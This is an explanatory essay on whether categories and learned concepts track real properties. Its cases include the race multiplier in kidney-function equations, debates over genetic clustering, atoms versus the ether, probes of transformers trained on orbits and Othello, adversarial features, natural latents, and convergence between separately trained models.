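The equation included the multiplier because Black participants in the American studies behind it had, on average, more creatinine in their blood at the same measured filtration rate. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but in 2021 Chi-yuan Hsu and colleagues found that differences in body composition did not account for the gap in patients with kidney disease. Replacing race with genetic ancestry gave estimates of about the same accuracy. When they used cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle, they could leave out both race and ancestry without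 losing accuracy. The racial category had therefore carried information about creatinine, not about how well the kidneys worked. Justine Bukabau and colleagues also found that the multiplier made estimates worse for healthy adults in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. It argued that race is a social category and that the multiplier ignored the diversity among Black patients and could delay their care. In the United States, for example, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimated filtration rate falls to 20. With the multiplier, a Black patient's estimate fell to 20 only when the same blood test would have given an estimate of 17.3 for a patient who was not Black.

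Lesley Inker and colleagues compared the old and new equations with directly measured filtration rates. The table gives the median error for each group.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

All three equations put at least 85% of estimates in each group within 30% of the measured value. The new equation's error for Black patients is about as large as the old one's, but in the opposite direction, and its error for everyone else is larger. The gap between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. The multiplier did improve predictions, and the task force did not need to deny this to argue for removing it. Equations based on both creatinine and cystatin C reduce the gap without using race.

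Whether racial groupings have any biological reality is a separate dispute. Richard Lewontin calculated in 1972 that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within local populations and only about 6% between the races people usually name. He concluded that racial classification has virtually no genetic significance. A. W. F. Edwards replied in 2003 that Lewontin had overlooked how genes vary together. If 30% of one population and 70% of another carry a variant, guessing someone's population from that variant alone will be wrong 30% of the time. With 21 independent variants of the same sort, guessing the population that most of them point to will be wrong less than 3% of the time.

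In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues had a program sort 1,056 people by 377 genetic markers. When they asked for five clusters, the results largely matched major geographical regions. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer argues that the racial categories of the US census refer to these five groups and are biologically real. Critics answer that the program would also have produced four clusters or six, and that much human variation changes gradually with distance. Even if Spencer is right, ancestry would be real in the sense of recording descent, and it would not follow that "Black" names a cause of high creatinine. (Race may also be real as a social category, which is a different claim.)

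### What atoms had that the ether lacked

Neither successful novel predictions nor expert opinion distinguishes the categories that survived from those that were later rejected. The ether theory of light correctly predicted a bright spot at the center of a disc's shadow. Laudan quotes Maxwell's view that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Maxwell held this view when many chemists doubted that atoms existed.

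The doubters changed their minds in the early twentieth century, after Einstein and Jean Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in water. Perrin estimated the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance both from how far the grains wandered and from how they thinned out with height. Other physicists estimated it from the blue of the sky and from radioactive decay. The estimates all lay between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The methods shared little beyond the assumption that molecules exist, so an error in one would not have reappeared in the rest.

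The failed categories, by contrast, each had only one kind of success, and each failed when somebody measured something else that it should have predicted correctly. Physicists never found several independent ways to measure the density of the ether, and the experiment that should have detected the Earth's motion through it detected none. Epicycles predicted the directions of celestial bodies well but their distances badly. The caloric theory came into doubt when Rumford tested whether the supply of caloric could run out. The kidney multiplier stopped being useful when researchers changed the population or the blood marker.

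Atoms passed such tests even though scientists had been wrong about much of their nature. John Dalton, who introduced the modern atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, thought atoms had no parts, but physicists had already found the electron by the time Perrin published his results.

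## Can a model predict well without finding the law behind its data?

Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be, but Newton's law of gravity explained why the orbits are ellipses, as well as why tides occur and apples fall. A neural network might likewise learn to predict orbits without learning the law of gravity. Researchers can test this with simulated orbits, because they know the law that produced the data.

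Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. (*R*² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet has not moved.

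### The inductive bias probe

To find out what lay behind this accuracy, Vafa and colleagues gave the network new tasks with so little data that its answers would mostly reflect its inductive bias. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Choose the state, meaning the facts that the network should rely on if it has found the law. For a planet and its sun, these are the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses, which together determine the planet's next position.
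2. Create many small datasets in which the answers depend only on the state. For the orbits, there were 100 datasets of 100 examples, and the answers in each were a different weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, that is, continue its training on the new task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. If the network generalises by state, two inputs with similar states should get similar answers from nearly every copy, and two inputs with very different states should often get different ones.

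The transformer did badly compared with a simple model that received the state directly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also tested it on gravity itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a sun of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². They fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including

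*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

The first formula does not depend on distance. The simple model that received the true state led to Newton's law in all five samples.

This comparison was a little unfair to the transformer. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out that mass from the positions, whereas the simple model was given it. Two other results avoid this problem. In the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass made no difference. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions should reveal both masses, and the search still returned a wrong formula, *m*₁/*e*ʳ. The failure therefore seems real, but the odd formulas should not be taken too literally, because a search for a formula always returns one, even if the predictions follow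 no simple law.

### Grouping states by what can happen next

The same probe gave mixed results for two simpler worlds. In one, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and cannot step off either end. In the other, two players place discs on the 64 squares of an Othello board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The networks received only lists of moves, not the walker's position or the state of the board. Their top prediction was a legal move every time for the walker and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

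For these worlds, the probe produces two scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures whether inputs in the same state get the same answer, and the second whether inputs in different states get different answers. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no Othello training before the probe scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network generalise by board position.

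The networks were more likely to mistakenly give two different boards the same answer if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The equivalent mistake for the walker is to treat the three middle positions as one, because every move is legal from each of them.

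That grouping is enough to choose a legal next move, but not to keep choosing legal moves for long. Two steps to the left take a walker from position 3 to the end of the line, but leave a walker who started at position 4 one step short of it. A network that never makes an illegal move must therefore compute the exact position. A transformer can recompute it at each step from the whole list of moves, while an LSTM has to carry it in memory, which may be why the LSTM did better on the probe.

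There is also direct evidence that a transformer can represent an Othello board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify the contents of a square from such a network's internal activity. The classifiers' error rate was as low as about 2%. Li and colleagues then altered the activity to encode a different board, and the network's predictions shifted to the moves legal on that board, even when no real game could have reached it.

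These findings are compatible, since a network can use a representation of the board to choose moves without relying on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues' own results also suggest that their transformer had learned something useful about the board. When they fine-tuned it to judge which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training.

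### The same data, two different concepts

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, one of the discrete symbols that a transformer reads. Each token begins as a random list of numbers, so the tokens for two neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

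It had learned this only roughly. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear fit between the tokens' numbers and the true coordinates had an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot calculate gravity if it cannot calculate distances. They concede that this network might store a better map in a form that a linear fit would miss, and the accuracy of its predictions suggests that it did.

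One repair is to use fewer bins, so that each appears more often in the data. In a simplified experiment, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Another repair is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then accumulated whenever the network used its own predictions as inputs, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the best settings, this version predicted more accurately than any version with bins.

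It still did not calculate forces precisely. That depended on the context length, the number of earlier positions that the network could use. Over a short time Δ*t*, a planet moves approximately according to

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at a steady speed, and the last adds the bend due to gravity. A network that receives only two positions must calculate the bend from the planet's current position, which amounts to calculating the force. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues looked in the networks' internal activity for the force and for the quantities that describe the ellipse. The table gives the approximate *R*² of the best linear fit for each.

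| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The ellipse-fitting network predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. If Liu and colleagues had kept only the most accurate network, they would have discarded the one that calculated forces.

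So the researchers' choice of constraint helped determine which concept appeared, and finding a concept in a network is partly evidence about how somebody built the network. But the result also depended on how gravity works. Two positions are enough only because a planet's acceleration depends on its current position and not on its earlier history. If gravity worked differently, the same constraint could have produced a network that predicted badly.

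Every orbit in the reply's main experiment was around a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not alter the network's internal activity to check whether it used its representation of the force, and they did not repeat the inductive bias probe. They showed that a transformer can learn to represent the force, but not that it would apply Newton's law to a new task.

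Freeborn gives another example of a constraint that matters, in a network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 60% of the possible pairs and soon got nearly all of them right, but for a long time it did badly on the other pairs. Then its accuracy on those rose sharply to almost 100%. The constraint was a penalty on large weights during training, which favours simpler solutions. According to earlier research that Freeborn cites, such a network keeps memorising indefinitely without the penalty.

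### Predictive features that people cannot see

The image features behind Buckner's version of Goodman's riddle also predict well but fail when an image is changed slightly. In one example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers assumed that such mistakes came from quirks in the training data.

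Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks had instead learned real regularities that are easy to disturb. Suppose that *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that *f*(*x*) is the value of some feature in image *x*, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0.

A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after an opponent makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image, and non-robust if it doesn't.

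To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they chose a class at random, altered the image slightly until a network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, an altered image might look like a dog labeled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

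In a harder version, they replaced each class label with a fixed alternative, so every dog might be labelled a cat. The visible features now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network was still right 43.7% of the time. It must have learned from patterns that people could not see, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

Even so, the patterns may not be features of cats and dogs. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner points out that a useful pattern can be an artefact, a by-product of how the data is processed. A lens flare in a photograph helps to predict where the light was, but nothing in the scene has its shape. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where the flickering sunlight reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spread across his vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that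 forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

On the other hand, people may be overlooking something real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Buckner therefore leaves the question open for each feature. He suggests tracing what causes a feature, checking whether quite different methods also find it, and seeing whether anyone can use it to control what happens. Engineers traced the faint checkerboards in computer-generated images, for example, to a setting in the operation that enlarged the image.

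Later work found that both explanations of the networks' mistakes were partly right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelling experiment and confirmed its main result. They also checked whether altered images that fooled one network changed the answers of four others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Some did, which suggests the alteration used a predictive feature of the data. Others exploited a blind spot in a single network, especially when the alteration was very small. This comparison can rule out an accident of one training run, but not an artefact that all five networks share because they have the same design.

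### Telling a proxy from the property

A proxy is something that usually accompanies the property of interest, so it can predict just as well under familiar conditions. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the network a new task, intervening, or changing the conditions.

A new task can help show whether a network has learned a property or only a proxy for it, provided the task depends on the property and the proxy is not enough to solve it. For instance, a network could predict positions by continuing a curve, but to predict forces it needs something equivalent to Newton's law. The new data must be scarce, or the network could learn the property from them. Comparing the network with an untrained one shows how much the earlier training contributed. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a network may represent the property without using it for the new task.

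Researchers can intervene on the network or on the world. Altering a network's activity, as Li and colleagues did, shows what the network relies on, but it will rely just as heavily on a representation that corresponds only to a proxy. An intervention on the world can distinguish the proxy from the real property. For example, medicine that stops a migraine aura does not change the forest. If biologists could alter a pattern that a network had found in proteins to produce the folds they wanted, Buckner would count this as strong evidence that the pattern was not a mere artefact. He accepts that some sciences cannot meet this standard, such as astronomy, because astronomers cannot move Mars.

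Researchers can still look for cases where conditions differ. Freeborn proposes changing things that should make no difference to the property, such as the snow behind the huskies, and checking that the predictions stay the same. Changing the property while keeping the proxy is equally useful, for example by photographing a wolf in a place where only huskies usually appear. Researchers have to decide beforehand which changes should matter, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on what they want to know.

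### Does an ellipse fitter track something real?

Freeborn trained two networks on a few of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It reproduced the planet's backward loops, but nothing in it corresponded to the shape of an orbit. The other fitted an adjustable elliptical orbit to the same observations. Its orbit had a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093. The network did not discover that orbits are elliptical, because Freeborn had built in that assumption. But the assumption allowed for a circle, which is an ellipse with an eccentricity of zero, and the network learned its nonzero value from the observations.

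Liu and colleagues' network learned to represent ellipses without being instructed to. A few numbers that predict a whole orbit easily pass Dennett's test for a real pattern, so Liu and colleagues understate what such a model learns when they describe it as effectively memorising its training data. One of the quantities they found, the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, points towards the planet's closest point to the sun. It stays fixed because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Under most other laws, that point would gradually move around the sun. The network had therefore learned a consequence of Newton's law, though not the law itself.

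The ellipse is a real regularity, but it holds in fewer conditions than the law of force and explains less. Gravity produces an orbit's shape, and the pull of other planets makes that shape only approximately an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. The discovery of Neptune gives the idea some support. An ellipse fitted to the positions of Uranus would have left small errors and no clue to their cause, whereas Le Verrier used Newton's law to trace them to Neptune.

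## When must two learners share a concept?

Liu and colleagues trained two networks on similar orbits, and one came to calculate forces while the other fitted ellipses. In 1975 W. V. Quine described the same problem for whole theories, which can make identical predictions while describing quite different underlying things. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that limit how far two learners that make the same predictions can differ. They call a hidden variable that meets these conditions a natural latent, and natural latents are the mathematical core of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

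Two imaginary learners, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which could be two parts of an object or one object at two times. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but they explain the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂ with different hidden variables, *A* for Alice and *B* for Bob. Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever variable Bob uses, anyone who knew its value could work out the value of *A*.

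### Mediation and redundancy

A hidden variable *L* mediates between the observables if it accounts for everything that connects them. Once someone knows *L*, learning *X*₁ does not help to predict *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × P(*X*₂ | *L*).

The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls. A run of sixes makes another six more likely to someone who doesn't know the bias, but once they know it, the earlier rolls don't help them predict the next one.

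A variable is redundant if each observable is enough to determine it without the other:

*L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, almost any small patch of the frame shows what colour the bicycle is. The redundancy error measures how far a variable *L* falls short of this. It is H(*L*|*X*), the average uncertainty about *L*, in bits, that remains after someone sees one observable, *X*.

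A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the exact states of two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Anyone who measures the temperature of one chunk also knows the temperature of the other, so temperature is redundant, at least approximately. Temperature also mediates. Collisions have scrambled every other connection between the chunks, so someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁.

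### Why a translation has to exist

The main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose *M* mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and *R* is redundant. For any fixed value of *M*, the two observables are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But both equal *R*, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can be certain to agree only if neither varies, so *R* has only one possible value for each value of *M*.

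Suppose Alice's variable is a natural latent. It is then redundant, and Bob's variable is a mediator, so his determines hers. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use any mediator, including *X*₁ itself, which qualifies because once *X*₁ is known, it provides no further information about *X*₂. *X*₁ must therefore determine Alice's variable. Bob could also choose *X*₂, so *X*₂ must determine her variable too, which makes it redundant by definition.

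The converse is so strict because Bob may use any mediator, however odd. Real learners have inductive biases in common and might share many concepts that are not natural latents. The theorem implies only that identical predictions do not guarantee that they will.

### A coin toss on two cards

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and prints the result on two cards. Alice's hidden variable is the toss. If the machine never misprints, either card reveals the toss, so the redundancy error is zero. Any variable Bob uses to explain why the cards match must also reveal the toss.

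Now suppose that the printer has a 10% chance of getting each card wrong, independently of the other. The toss still mediates perfectly, but one card no longer settles what it was. The redundancy error is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

or almost half of the one bit that the toss contains.

Bob can now do without the toss. The cards match if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Bob could therefore suppose that the first card is random and that the machine copies it onto the second with an 18% error rate. His predictions about the cards would be exactly the same as Alice's, but someone who knew his hidden variable, the first card, would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about hers, the toss. The theorem limits this uncertainty to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0.94 bits here. A limit that high gives Alice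 almost no guarantee of a translation, even though neither of them predicts any worse.

If the machine instead prints more cards, in two batches of 11 with the same error rate per card, the majority in a batch is wrong only about three times in 10,000. The redundancy error then drops below 0.004 bits, so any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches must again almost determine the result of the toss.

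Unlike the result of a toss, the exact value of many ordinary quantities can't be recovered from one observation. For these, Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker condition, which requires only that the second observable add almost nothing about the hidden variable once someone has seen the first. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples at about the same temperatures. Someone who has seen the mirror learns little more about the temperature from the skin. They still don't know the exact temperature, but either observation shows whether it is in the range where mirrors fog.

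Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a variable meets the weaker condition, there is also one that meets the strict condition about as well. Their 2025 proof contained an error that they could not repair, but a new proof followed in August 2026. The concept that learners must share may therefore be coarser than the one a person would name, such as "cold" instead of "4°C".

### What the theorems take for granted

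The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables. They therefore do not apply to Goodman's riddle, where someone who expects all emeralds to be green and someone who expects them all to be grue make different predictions about emeralds first seen after 2030.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables, and the division can determine whether there is a natural latent. The speed of a single molecule is a poor guide to the temperature of a gas, so temperature is redundant only across chunks that contain a great many molecules. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a die. Their limit on the error is very loose if each roll is a separate observable, but much tighter if the observables are two batches of 500 rolls.

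The theorems also do not show that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value in both observables and accounts for their whole connection. The two unreliable cards are related, but they have no such quantity. All four combinations of heads and tails are possible, so no fact about one card is certain to hold for the other.

Even when a natural latent exists, Bob may never use it. The theorem implies that his variable contains enough information to calculate Alice's. If he models a gas by tracking every molecule, his model determines the temperature, but he never has to calculate it. A complete description of an orbit likewise determines both the ellipse and the force, so the theorems could not have predicted which one each network in Liu and colleagues' work would represent.

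Wentworth and Lorell do expect many learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains at least as much information, so it should suit a learner with little room to store or transmit information. It is also the largest redundant variable, which should suit a learner that can't rely on any single observation. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. Wentworth (2025) adds in his annual research update, *The Plan*, that natural latents leave open how a mind would represent the information and what laws connect high-level variables.

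### Do concepts depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that learners who share concepts almost always do so because they are alike. A system with a colour camera might form a concept of blue that an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera would lack. Honeybees respond to a dance that gives the location of flowers, but people needed years of research to understand it. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis who excludes every such case because the learners' senses, surroundings, limits or goals differ could be left claiming only that identical learners form identical concepts.

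The essay uses a game on a board of 36 black and white squares to isolate the effect of goals. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably need the concept "top half" and the second the concept "rim", even though they see the same board.

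The game's squares start out in random colours, so no part of the board carries information about any other part, and there is nothing for a natural latent to explain. The game is therefore not a counterexample to the theorems, but it does show that a concept can be useful because of a goal alone. One reader replied that if both players shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do.

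In his reply, Wentworth concedes that learners need mostly the same environment, and that weaker ones may use only some of the natural concepts in it. He does not accept that they need similar senses or goals, as long as their goals reward general ability and they develop that ability. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as science advanced. He says it would count against the hypothesis if capable learners with different goals failed to converge on the same concepts. That makes the hypothesis testable, but it also makes it a claim about highly capable learners, who *could* acquire each other's concepts, and much less about which concepts any particular network already has.

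Martín Soto raised the same objection about gases in *The conversation* (2024), a dialogue with Wentworth. He argued that pressure doesn't help someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be. Wentworth answered that nothing else helps either, because collisions make the molecule's later position unpredictable without extremely precise measurements. Soto concluded that pressure is a good summary only of what an observer's senses can distinguish, so an observer with different senses might need a different summary. Wentworth agreed, but added that generally intelligent observers can learn new concepts when they need them. Soto then suggested that such observers can also get past the limits of their senses, as people do with thermal cameras. He thought it reasonable to expect them to end up with similar concepts, but wanted quantitative arguments for how similar.

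### Is temperature a property of the gas?

In *The Plan*, Wentworth describes his approach as "territory-first", meaning that he starts from the physical system and says little about any mind. In a gas, collisions leave only the conserved quantities useful for prediction, however intelligent the observer is. On this view, a few numbers can summarise the gas because of what the gas is like.

Critics reply that physicists have to make choices before they can derive temperature from the motions of molecules. Entropy, for example, depends on how many arrangements of the molecules are compatible with what someone has measured. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so in classical physics one has to divide the possibilities into cells and count those, and nothing in the theory fixes the size of a cell. This is true of entropy, but the choice makes no difference to temperature. If *S* is the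 entropy and *E* the energy, the temperature *T* is given by

1/*T* = d*S*/d*E*,

with the volume and the number of molecules held fixed. Smaller cells add the same amount to the entropy at every energy, so the slope stays the same.

Another objection is that the laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they cannot by themselves explain why a gas settles into equilibrium in only one direction of time. Physicists usually add the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The territory-first argument needs this assumption, but the assumption is about the universe and doesn't depend on the observer.

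Temperature also has no single microscopic basis. In a thin gas it is proportional to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but the radiation inside a hot oven also has a temperature, and radiation contains no molecules. This makes it hard to define temperature as one microscopic property. It is less of a problem for treating temperature as a natural latent, because the air and the radiation in the oven reach the same temperature and one can measure it from either, which makes it redundant across two very different things.

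The critics have a stronger case about timescales. If an electric current heats a plasma, a gas of free electrons and ions, the electrons can be much hotter than the ions until collisions even out the difference. An observer needs two temperatures to predict the plasma's behaviour over a very short time, but only one after waiting long enough. So the best summary depends on how far apart *X*₁ and *X*₂ are in time, which the observer chooses. Once the observer has chosen, whether one number is enough depends on the plasma. This is close to Slater's view of kinds, on which researchers' interests determine which question they ask but not its answer.

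### From a shared concept to a real property

The theorems are about the probabilities that Alice and Bob assign, so they would hold even if both were wrong about the world. If almost every husky photograph in a collection shows snow, nearly any patch of background reveals the snow, so two networks could share a concept that tracks it. On their own, the theorems support only the weakest of the four claims about reality, that the concept tracks a regularity in the data. They support the second claim, that it tracks a regularity in the world, if the shared predictions also hold for independently gathered data.

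That support is stronger when the observables are more different. Two chunks of the same gas are very similar. Perrin's case for atoms was more impressive because phenomena as different as jittering grains and the blue of the sky gave nearly the same value for Avogadro's number.

A natural latent need not be a natural kind. The text of today's newspaper is a natural latent between two copies of it, because someone can learn the text from either copy, and once they know it, a smudge on one copy doesn't help them predict smudges on the other. Redundancy resembles the clustering in Slater's definition of a kind, but Slater also requires the clustering to be stable across circumstances, and the theorems concern a single set of probabilities.

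A natural latent also doesn't have to be independent of minds. For example, if a screen in Chicago and a screen in Paris both show the current price of wheat, that price is a natural latent between them.

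## Do separately trained models agree, and what explains the agreement?

The theorems about natural latents apply to learners that make identical predictions. Real networks rarely do, so researchers have to measure whether their concepts match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) surveys such measurements and argues that networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. It proposes that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

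The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the modern version, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the physical world casts them. Phillip Isola, the team's senior member, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that vision and language models match because "they're both shadows of the same world".

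Two critics, Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe the mathematical argument behind the proposal. Suppose the world is a series of events. The pointwise mutual information of two events *a* and *b* measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))].

If dogs appear in 1% of scenes, leads in 2% and both in 0.5%, they occur together 25 times as often as chance predicts. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is about 4.6 bits. Some common training methods push a network to represent things so that the similarity between any two approximates their PMI. If pictures and sentences both recorded every event without losing information, the PMI would be the same in both, and vision and language networks trained this way with unlimited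 data and capacity would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences lose information, so the argument gives a reason to expect some agreement but does not show how much.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers cannot compare two networks unit by unit, because the seventh unit in one has no connection with the seventh unit in the other. They compare relations between items instead. Mutual nearest neighbours, the measure that Huh and colleagues favoured, starts with *n* items, such as captioned pictures. For each item, the researcher finds the *k* items that the vision network represents most similarly, does the same for the language network, and counts how many appear on both lists:

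score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / *k*).

If the vision network's three nearest neighbours for a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat, and the language network's are a wolf, a fox and a leash, the networks share two of the three neighbours, so the dog's score is 2/3.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a global measure, which uses every pair of items and not only close ones. The researcher subtracts each unit's average activity and makes a table of the similarities between all the items for each network. If *Kᵢⱼ* and *Lᵢⱼ* are the entries for items *i* and *j* in the two tables, then

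CKA = Σ *Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²).

The result is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can score highly on such measures without being alike. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. If the activity in two wide networks were pure noise, the lists of numbers for different items would be almost at right angles to one another. Each item would then resemble only itself in both networks, so their tables would match. With *n* items and *d* units per layer, the CKA of pure noise is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.5 for 1,024 items and 1,024 units. Activity in real networks varies in fewer directions than noise, so the inflation is smaller. Mutual nearest neighbours hardly has this problem. Its chance score with *k* neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1) however wide the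 networks are, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they test every layer of one network against every layer of the other and report the best match. The number of chances for a lucky result therefore grows with depth, from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show how high a score can get by chance. If *t* is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

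(observed score − *t*) / (1 − *t*),

or zero if that is negative. An observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They add that similarity scores have no true scale to check against, so their results fail to support global convergence but do not disprove it.

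In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixed two differences. CKA covers all pairs of items and takes account of how similar they are, whereas mutual nearest neighbours considers only which items are close. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores the amount of similarity. For each network, they built a minimum spanning tree, which connects all 1,024 items using 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. After the correction, all 204 pairs scored above chance, and more capable models generally scored higher.

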